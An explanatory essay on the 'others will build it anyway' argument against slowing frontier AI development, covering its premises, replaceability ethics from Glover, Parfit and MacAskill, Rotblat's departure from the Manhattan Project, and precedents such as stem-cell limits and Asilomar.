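# Should AI development continue under American leadership? The argument that competitors will build it regardless

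## The argument and its premises

In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a common reply to proposals to stop or slow its development is that competitors will build it regardless. Those who make this argument believe that if the United States held back, the technology would still be developed and someone else, usually identified as China, would take the lead. Some conclude from this only that a ban in one country would be futile, others that the United States has to stay ahead, and others that it must not slow down at all.

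President Donald Trump gave perhaps the shortest official version of the argument on September 13, 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Some executives talk the same way as Trump. In a White House transcript archived by the American Presidency Project, Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD, tells him that "we are all in to make sure that America wins the AI race".

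Trump's remark is about the stakes. He didn't say what counts as winning, whether the United States would lose if it slowed down, or what it might risk if it didn't. A full argument for his answer has to address all three questions.

### Who builds frontier AI, and the terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Unlike a program that does one job, such as reading X-rays, the same frontier model can write software, answer legal questions and plan an experiment. A handful of American companies build the strongest models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies closest behind them are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

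That is the main reason people describe the contest as one between two countries. An AFP report, published by Hürriyet Daily News as *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), calls them the world's two leading AI powers. One country's lead is the time the other takes to match its best models, and estimates of the American lead usually run to months. In January 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told PolitiFact that Chinese companies take roughly six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Another reason is that the two countries control the inputs. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) points out that countries which depend on American or Chinese chips, data centres and models may have to live with rules they had little part in writing.

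The chief input is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from advanced chips. Kumari cites a White House figure, reported by *Fortune*, that 74 per cent of the world's compute is in the United States. American export controls, which limit foreign sales of these chips and the machines that make them, have pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips and methods that need less hardware.

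A follower can also learn from the leader's products through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This differs from stealing a model's weights, the internal numbers it acquires in training, which would give the thief the model itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists measures against both distillation and weight theft, along with chip restrictions, among the things Amodei wants. These measures bear on the argument because a country's lead depends on how much it holds its followers back as well as on how fast it moves.

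Pacing and a moratorium are different kinds of restraint. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A moratorium halts a defined kind of AI development, in one state or several. An objection that is strong against a moratorium in the United States alone may be weak against a few months of pacing, or against a moratorium that China joins.

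Researchers use "superintelligence", often abbreviated ASI, for AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. American officials have recently used the word differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29, whose title proclaims "The Era of Super Intelligence", announces an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence". Given this usage, he was talking about the existing AI industry. The difference matters because some defenders of racing use the word as researchers do, and the stakes they describe would not follow from the officials' sense.

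### Four premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument against slowing down runs as follows.

1. The replacement premise: if the United States stops or slows, others will reach the same capabilities about as soon.
2. The leadership premise: the world goes worse if a rival government, chiefly China's, gets there first.
3. The speed premise: the United States can keep its lead only by not slowing down.
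4. The comparison premise: the dangers added by going fast are smaller than the danger of being overtaken.

Conclusion: the United States should not slow down.

Few people state all four premises, and many don't need them all because they are defending a more modest claim. The claim that a local ban achieves nothing, for example, rests on the replacement premise alone. It does not depend on who gets there first or whether the technology is good, so someone who expects AI to be a catastrophe can consistently make it, and so can a legislator in a country with almost no AI industry. But it depends heavily on the words "about as soon" in that premise. If others would arrive two years later, a ban delays the technology by two years, and Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety. Replacement after a long delay supports only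 the claim that a local ban is not a permanent solution, which hardly anyone disputes.

"America must lead" rests on the leadership premise. It also assumes that some rival can build advanced AI, though not that the rival is close to doing so. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". A person can agree with Bessent and still favour slowing down, provided that the American lead is long enough to give up some of it, or that export controls and better security can lengthen it.

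The conclusion that America must not slow down depends on all four premises. Without the replacement premise, there may be no competitor to overtake a United States that slows. Without the leadership premise, being overtaken is a commercial disappointment and perhaps a blow to national pride, but not a reason to accept serious danger. Without the speed premise, the United States could slow down and still keep its lead. A reader who accepts these three premises but rejects the comparison premise may conclude that losing the lead is the lesser evil.

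The premises can also undermine one another. The replacement premise is most plausible if rivals are close behind. But if they are only a few months behind, being first lasts only a few months, and a defender of the leadership premise has to explain why so short a period matters. One possible answer is that a few months could bring a decisive advantage, a lead that would let its holder overpower or dictate to every rival. If the American lead is wide, there is room to slow down without losing it, which weakens the speed premise. A defender can say that the United States is far ahead, or that China is about to overtake it, but has trouble using both claims at once. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) pursues this objection by asking what it means to lead: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long.

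The comparison premise is the one that people most often leave unstated, and a little arithmetic shows what it involves. Let $H$ be the harm of being overtaken, $p_s$ the chance of being overtaken if the United States slows, and $p_f$ the chance if it does not. Let $D$ be the expected harm that going fast adds, through accidents, misuse and loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' and society's wishes in a way that people cannot correct). Going fast is then the better choice only if

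$$D < (p_s - p_f) \times H$$

Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down raises the chance of being overtaken from 20 to 50 per cent, and that being overtaken would do 100 units of harm. Going fast then prevents 30 units of expected harm, and the argument succeeds if the dangers it adds come to less than that. Comparing those dangers with the full 100 is an easy mistake to make, and it assumes that a country is certain to be overtaken if it slows down and certain not to be if it doesn't.

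The other three premises affect the terms of this inequality. The leadership premise is that $H$ is large. The replacement and speed premises together imply that $p_s$ is well above $p_f$. The replacement premise also makes $D$ smaller, since American speed does not add a disaster that a Chinese developer would have caused anyway. Critics who attribute every AI risk to American speed miss this strength of the argument. But nobody has reliable figures for any of these terms, so two people can agree that China is close behind and that a Chinese lead would be bad and still disagree about whether to slow down.

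General optimism about AI doesn't settle the matter either. In AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), a later version of the same wire story, Trump denies that he is trying to minimise the risks and adds that AI is "going to be more good than bad, but by a lot". He may well be right, but the comparison premise is about two speeds of development, and a technology that does far more good than harm can do better still at the slower speed.

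### Three conclusions that people run together

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three conclusions as one: that AI development should continue somewhere, that it should continue in the United States, and that it should continue at full speed.

The replacement premise does not establish even the weakest of these conclusions. It is a prediction that development *will* continue somewhere, which is no reason to think that it *should*. That conclusion also requires a view about the benefits of AI, such as curing diseases or making poor countries richer, and about whether they are worth the risks. The leadership premise is needed to conclude that development should continue in the United States, and the speed and comparison premises are needed to conclude that it should continue there at full speed.

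Amodei is the clearest example of someone who accepts the first two conclusions and rejects the third. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the same paragraph, he writes that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". His company, Anthropic, has acted on this to some extent. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and the company says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready by January.

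This is consistent because Amodei rejects the speed premise. He believes that American companies can slow down somewhat and still be ahead. But Kumari notes that if they slowed by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects could move in front, which Amodei regards as a serious danger to national security. How much slowing he can consistently recommend therefore depends on how long the lead is and whether it would shrink while the Americans waited. He is also an interested party. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that it is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. That is a reason to check his claims about the lead carefully, but it does not make his position any less coherent.

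It is unclear how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, separates three objections in Amodei's text: authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first depends on what anyone else does. If it were his whole case, he should welcome a pause that included every relevant party, and thezvi asks him to say whether he would. The same question applies to anyone who cites Chinese competition as a reason to keep building. Someone who would continue even if China verifiably stopped has some other reason for building, so facts about Chinese AI won't change their mind.

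### The main camps

Trump and Republican leaders such as House Speaker Mike Johnson accept that AI needs some safeguards but put keeping the lead over China first. Amodei and others who favour pacing want frontier AI development to continue in the United States, but more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed the idea. So has Musk, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his three-word reply outlines no policy. Karpf and others deny that anything about the future of AI is inevitable and do not trust the companies to regulate themselves. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the supposed danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Supporters of a moratorium, an idea dating from at least 2023, want to halt the most dangerous work altogether, preferably by agreement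 between countries. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, publicly rejects the idea of a contest that one country wins. He said in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

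## Whether "someone else will build it" is a reason to build it

The replacement premise is a prediction, but people often use it as an excuse, reasoning that there is no harm in doing something others will do anyway. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, used this excuse to defend arms exports in July 2002. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him as saying that the result of stopping would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". The excuse can fail because others may not fully replace what one actor withdraws, or because taking part may be wrong even if they do.

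### Full replacement, partial replacement and delay

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, someone slightly less efficient would have taken it and saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a worker leaves a harmful industry and the replacement does nine tenths as much damage, leaving prevents one tenth of the damage. A worker is fully replaced only if someone else does all of the same work just as soon.

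With a new technology, partial replacement usually amounts to a delay. A government that cancels an arms sale may prevent it for good, whereas a discovery that one laboratory passes up is still there for another to make later. A simple formula gives the size of the delay. Suppose that one actor supplies a share $a$ of worldwide progress and then stops, and that others make up a fraction $r$ of what it withdraws. The pace of progress falls from 1 to

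$$1 - a(1 - r)$$

As an illustration, if $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$, the world loses 0.3 of its pace and the others make up 0.15. The pace falls to 0.85, and a path that would have taken ten years takes about 11.8. If the others made up nothing, it would take about 14.3 years, and if they made up everything, it would still take ten. If the actor halved its work instead of stopping, it would withdraw only 0.15, and with $r$ still at 0.5 the path would take about 10.8 years.

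People who say that others will build it anyway tend to go from the claim that $r$ is above zero, which is almost certainly true of AI, to the claim that it is one. In this example, others would have to do about 70 per cent of the missing work just to cut the delay to a year. By Amodei's reckoning, even a one-year delay could be worthwhile, though it would postpone cures as well as accidents. The formula doesn't include who gets there first, so it can't be used to settle worries about a Chinese lead.

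Estimating $r$ is also hard. Benjamin Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) points out that replacement happens in chains, because whoever takes the vacant job leaves another job for someone else to fill. Something similar should hold for companies. A developer that takes over abandoned AI work needs engineers and chips, and may take them from other AI projects. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had helped to popularise the replaceability argument, but later qualified it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It advised people not to be confident that they have little impact without a much more detailed analysis than people usually do.

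### Glover's argument and the replies to it

Suppose, though, that someone else really would do all the same work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover considered this harder case in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Few people would accept this excuse from a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, although there was always someone else to take those jobs too. Yet Glover finds it very hard to refute, at least for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, summarises his position as being that an act that really makes no difference isn't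 wrong, but many acts that seem to make none do have effects.

One reason they seem to make none is that the effects are small. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they have qualms about doing it again, but notice that each plate holds 100 beans. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes him as saying that "the pleasure derived from one baked bean is below the discrimination threshold", meaning that nobody could notice the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave with all the food and a clear conscience. Glover concludes that a share of a harm counts as part of the harm even when nobody can detect it separately, which he calls the principle of divisibility. It is a good answer to a developer who says that its contribution to a dangerous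 race is too small to matter. It doesn't answer the weapons scientist, whose point is that the full harm will occur whatever he does.

Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects another familiar reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A fair description of the scientist's act must include the equally able replacement who is waiting, and if every scientist in that position took the job, the outcome would be no worse. Someone can insist on leaving the replacement out of the description, but then following the test may lead to disaster. Glover's example is a state in a balance of nuclear terror that ignores how the others will react, disarms alone and is destroyed. Defenders of American AI can fairly argue in the same way that even if the world would be better off if everybody stopped, it doesn't follow that one country should stop by itself.

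Glover thinks side effects offer a better reason to refuse. The scientist could instead do useful work that his replacement might not have done. His refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and deliberately worked as slowly as he could, years of bad faith would be hard to confine to one part of his life. Glover admits that none of this is decisive for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers. Side effects matter more when the person refusing is well known, and Glover gives Bertrand Russell as an example of someone whose conduct could have mattered enormously. The United States is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, because other governments and companies would notice if it held back, whatever they then decided to do.

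All these replies look for some difference that the act makes. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reply that doesn't depend on finding one. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Since he would have died without either one of the shots, neither shooter would have done wrong if only the effects of single acts counted. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If several companies together cause a disaster that would not have happened had they all refrained, each shares in the wrong, even if it can prove that the others would have caused the disaster anyway.

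Some people go further and refuse to take part whatever the outcome. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who declared that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but distrusts the principle, because others may suffer as a result of their refusal. He cites a case invented by Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to execute twenty captives and offer to release nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Even Williams, who was arguing against settling such questions by counting lives, thought that the visitor should probably shoot. Complicity is therefore a reason not to build, but a weak one for somebody whose participation would prevent much greater harm.

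### Arms sales and the atomic bomb

Arms sales show that the strength of this argument depends on the facts. In 2014, after Hong Kong police had used British-made tear gas on unarmed protesters, the foreign secretary Philip Hammond said, "They could buy CS gas from the US." James Christensen quotes the remark in *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?* and calls this defence the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. His main objection is that it is often false, because the victims of oppressive regimes often end up worse off than they would have been without the sale.

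Hammond was probably right about tear gas, which many countries make. The claim is less convincing for advanced weapons with few suppliers. The Trump administration made the same claim in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and researchers at the Stimson Center, a think tank, argue that it exaggerates the risks of refusing. The Campaign Against Arms Trade denies in *They say* that Saudi Arabia could easily replace British weapons. The group wants the sales to stop, but one can at least check whether another supplier could step in. Frontier AI resembles combat aircraft more than tear gas because only a handful of companies can build it, though a finished model, unlike an aircraft, is easy to copy.

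The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one. In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, quoted in Miller (2005), *leaving manhatten project*, he recalls persuading himself that only the threat of retaliation with an Allied bomb could stop the Germans from using theirs. This is a better reason than the weapons scientist's. Rotblat thought his work would do good, provided that the Germans were really building a bomb. He didn't claim that it made no difference.

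He had doubts about that early on. He kept working, he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year he learned that the Germans had long since abandoned their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

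Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason and stayed when it no longer applied. *Rotblat Account*, another extract from the 1985 article, lists the explanations they gave him. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He adds that these were the scientists with a conscience, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

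Rotblat doesn't claim that his departure delayed the bomb, and it probably didn't. If it did any good, it was through the side effects that Glover describes, which Rotblat could hardly have counted on in 1944. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

The fear of a German bomb may have been reasonable, because the Allies couldn't see into the German programme and underestimating it could have been catastrophic. But the same uncertainty kept the work going long after the original reason for it had gone, and by then people had found other reasons to continue. Anyone who builds AI because of a rival should therefore decide in advance what evidence about the rival would make them stop. Rotblat wrote of a similar situation, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same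 way."

### When everyone uses the argument

Suppose two companies would both prefer not to build a dangerous model, but each goes ahead because it expects the other to. Each prediction is correct, but only because both companies act on their predictions. They are still wrong to call the model inevitable, since it would not exist if both had held back. Parfit's two shooters could each likewise say that the victim would have died anyway.

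Parfit doesn't conclude that each should simply stop. He thinks a person who did the best he could alone may still have failed to do what he ought, if he belonged to a group that could have done better together and he could have persuaded it to. A government can therefore say that its rival will build regardless if it has offered a verifiable halt and been refused, but its position is much weaker if it cites the rival's plans and won't discuss a halt.

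However, the argument is self-fulfilling only for developers who build mainly because they fear being overtaken. Others want advanced AI for profit, for prestige or for their armed forces, and would build it even if they had no competitors. Among those driven by fear, either restraint or the lack of it may spread. Glover calls such feedback a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. He concedes that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Endorsing an idea takes little effort, so Altman and Musk's endorsement of Amodei's call to pace the frontier was at best a faint sign of a spiral of restraint.

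Taking part can also make others go faster. A leader shows its competitors what is possible and gives them something to catch up with. Amodei, whose company has every reason to play this down, writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The phrase "with us or without us" leaves this effect out, because it suggests that AI arrives at the same time whoever builds it. The effect means that $r$ in the formula can be negative: when the leader withdraws, the others slow down too. If $r$ were −0.5 in the earlier example, the pace would fall to 0.55 and the ten-year path would take about 18 years. How much Chinese developers in particular gain from American progress is a separate, empirical question.

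A builder that claims to make AI safer by taking part therefore has to offset the risk it adds by leaving everyone less time to prepare. In the earlier case, the world would take 11.8 years without this builder and ten with it. If, again for illustration, each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, the builder's presence would add about 1.8 points. It would have to remove more than that through its influence on how people build AI.

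### The careful builder

Defenders of British arms sales make a similar argument. They say that if Britain stopped selling, less responsible countries would replace it as a supplier and British restraints would disappear. MacAskill makes the philosophical case for taking a job that will exist anyway. If a conscientious person would do less harm in it than the replacement, he argues, taking it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. In his view, taking the job can still be the better choice if it changes who gets hurt, as long as the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is large enough. He excludes jobs such as hired killer or concentration camp guard. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

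Schindler is an awkward example for an AI company to follow, because he did good partly by doing his job badly. George, a chemist invented by Williams, could likewise do good by taking a job at a chemical weapons factory and slowing the work, which the person hired in his place would pursue with more zeal. A frontier AI company can't easily do the same, because it needs a strong model to attract customers, staff and attention.

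Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to make others adopt them. He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. The company can publish its safety methods for anyone to use, and its reputation can attract staff whom other companies want. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, the careful company reduces the risk from models it did not build, which is more than Schindler's defence requires.

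The evidence for this strategy is mostly Amodei's own testimony. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates it and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also acknowledges many mistakes. None of this measures how much safer or faster other companies have become.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the recruiting story describes something real, though he suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which induces others to do both. This is worthwhile only if the standards at the top are high enough to make superintelligence safe, and he considers them "woefully inadequate". Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find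 that out in time, a problem similar to the one Rotblat's colleagues had.

Mowshowitz adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. The benefits of having a careful company in the industry therefore don't justify all of its speed. To defend being first rather than a close second, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence is worth the extra acceleration, and he hasn't tried to measure either. His recent support for pacing suggests that he too now puts more weight on the acceleration.

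It is also unclear how far the defence extends from companies to countries. The recruiting effect depends on companies competing for the same people. An engineer who picks Anthropic over OpenAI can tell OpenAI why, but a company in Hangzhou that never made her an offer will not learn her reasons. Published safety methods spread more easily, since Chinese developers could adopt them whether or not the company that published them was in the lead.

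## What local bans have done to research and industry elsewhere

Nobody can measure in advance how much of the lost work others would replace if America withdrew from AI. But governments and scientists have often restricted an activity in one place while it stayed legal elsewhere, and those cases give some idea of how large the fraction $r$ in the replacement formula tends to be.

A restriction causes displacement if the activity moves elsewhere, and $r$ is one if all of it moves. It causes spillover if people elsewhere copy the restriction, which makes $r$ negative because other places do less too. If neither happens, the result is plain reduction, where the world loses whatever stopped locally and $r$ is zero. Many restrictions have a mixture of these effects.

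Growth elsewhere after a ban doesn't prove that the ban displaced activity, since the growth might have happened anyway. Better evidence would be a break from the earlier trend, a difference from similar activities that nobody restricted, or particular firms and researchers who moved. Shares of a world total can mislead. If a country that makes 40 of the world's 100 units of something cuts its output to 20, the share of all other countries rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although their output hasn't changed.

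### Activity that continued elsewhere

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and water, and resumed approvals in 2022. Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) puts Singapore's capacity in 2021 at about 1,000 megawatts (MW). Across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, the market research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 MW by February 2024 and dated most of the growth to the previous three years. Later that year the South China Morning Post (2024) reported that Johor was the fastest-growing market in Southeast Asia and gave Singapore's pause as a reason.

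Some of this must be displacement, because a data centre in Johor can serve many of the same customers. But the pause probably doesn't explain all of it. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* cites a report that Singapore added 768 MW between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 MW a year. At that pace, a three-year pause would have prevented about 450 MW of new capacity. The actual loss was probably smaller, since the property company JLL lists several data centres that still opened in 2021 and 2022. Even the full 450 MW would be less than half of Johor's 1,500 MW. The comparison is rough, because DC Byte's total includes sites that were only planned, and because Singapore might have grown faster than before without the pause.

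Johor also attracted data centres with plentiful land and cheaper power, according to Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). The property site EdgeProp dates the start of the boom to the end of 2022. Singapore had lifted the pause by then, although a quota of 60 MW a year still kept new applications well below the old pace. Singapore also postponed some of its growth rather than losing it. In May 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*.

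The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, and both countries later joined the 1972 treaty that bans them. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme anyway, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Strictly speaking, work did not move from the United States to the Soviet Union, whose programme was decades old and might well have continued whatever the Americans did. But the replacement premise only requires that a rival carries on. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives this programme as its best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

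The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it and ignore it. That is a good reason to insist on verification in any AI agreement. The United States may not have lost much by its renunciation, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up a technology that nothing else could match would be riskier.

### Restraint that spread

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. They had no authority over foreign laboratories, but researchers abroad generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, but still ruled out the most dangerous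 experiments. The United States issued official guidelines the following year, and other countries adopted rules of their own.

Conditions favoured this spillover. Few laboratories could do the work, many of the scientists knew each other, and public funders could enforce the rules that followed. The scientists also gave up little, because the moratorium lasted only months and ended once they had agreed on precautions. The moratorium is a better precedent for pacing AI development than for stopping it.

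Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child, even though the United States has no federal law against human cloning. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists human cloning and the genetic modification of people among the valuable technologies that the world has held back from. She notes that countries barely pursue genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it and she thinks it would make them more competitive.

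A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, broke this norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. The norm didn't stop a determined scientist with modest resources. But China punished him and tightened its law instead of taking advantage of Western scruples, which Americans often expect it to do with AI. The temptation was fairly weak, though, because editing embryos promised no quick military or commercial advantage. A single violation may also matter more with AI. AI Impacts points out that the risk from most technologies grows with the amount people build, whereas one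 powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

### The American limits on stem cell research

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. Only research on existing cell lines could still receive federal money, and *International Stem Cell Collaboration* counts 21 such lines. The limits lasted until March 2009, and many people expected American science to fall behind.

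Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* by comparing embryonic stem cell research with two fields that Bush had not restricted: other stem cell research and RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. They sorted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells, and many more in the other two fields, by the countries where the authors worked. They also divided countries outside the United States into those with flexible policies on embryonic stem cells and those with constrained ones.

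| Share of publications | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was no lower for embryonic stem cells than for the other fields. It should have been lower if the limits had driven the research out of the United States. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found that the American contribution stayed high, though they note that others had concluded from publication numbers that the country was falling behind.

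One reason is that states funded the research themselves, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. From about that year, publications rose sharply in the states that had started funding early and declined in those that never did. American scientists also turned to colleagues abroad. They worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. So the limits changed where and with whom people did the research, even though the American total held up.

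This is weak evidence about what a ban would do, because Bush cut off one source of money and left the research legal. Germany, Japan, France and the other constrained countries are a harder test, and their share was less than half their share in the other fields. Vakili and colleagues conclude that restricting research in one place may drive it to freer ones. But the shares alone can't establish that, because the flexible countries' share would have risen even if their scientists had done no extra work.

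Interviews are more suggestive. Researchers in China, India and Brazil said that the reluctance of the United States and some other countries had given them an opening in regenerative medicine. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that American scientists fell somewhat behind in creating new stem cell lines, the work that Bush had targeted, while scientists in countries with more flexible policies put more effort into it. The overall figures hide this shift because such work made up less than a tenth of publications. A restriction on training the largest AI models could similarly move that work abroad without much effect on the total amount of AI research.

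### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Grace's full list is much longer and includes nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. She adds that progress can be slow even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

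Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force as unlimited, so they assume that if they can't delay AI forever, they can't delay it at all. Inferring full replacement from partial replacement is the same mistake. She argues that people dismiss slowing AI too quickly, but doesn't claim that slowing it would certainly be wise.

Many technologies fail because they are too expensive or don't work, and these failures aren't evidence of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. One case is geoengineering, which AI Impacts estimates could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Yet the countries with the most to gain haven't tried it, and opposition from scientists and activists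 has blocked most research.

The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who would have benefited. A country that pays to cool the planet shares the benefit with everyone else, whereas a company that builds a better AI model can sell it.

Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies, argues that innovation seldom moves abroad, because most innovation in an industry takes place in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to rebuild. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger (2023) says that after American regulation made new nuclear reactors uneconomical, other countries kept building them but relied on pre-1970 designs. Even an experimental molten salt reactor in China follows one that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1960s.

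Heninger infers that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping people from copying what already exists. If the same is true of AI, an American halt would delay new capabilities more than it would delay China in matching current ones. But one industry is weak evidence, and the old reactor designs may have survived partly because they worked well enough.

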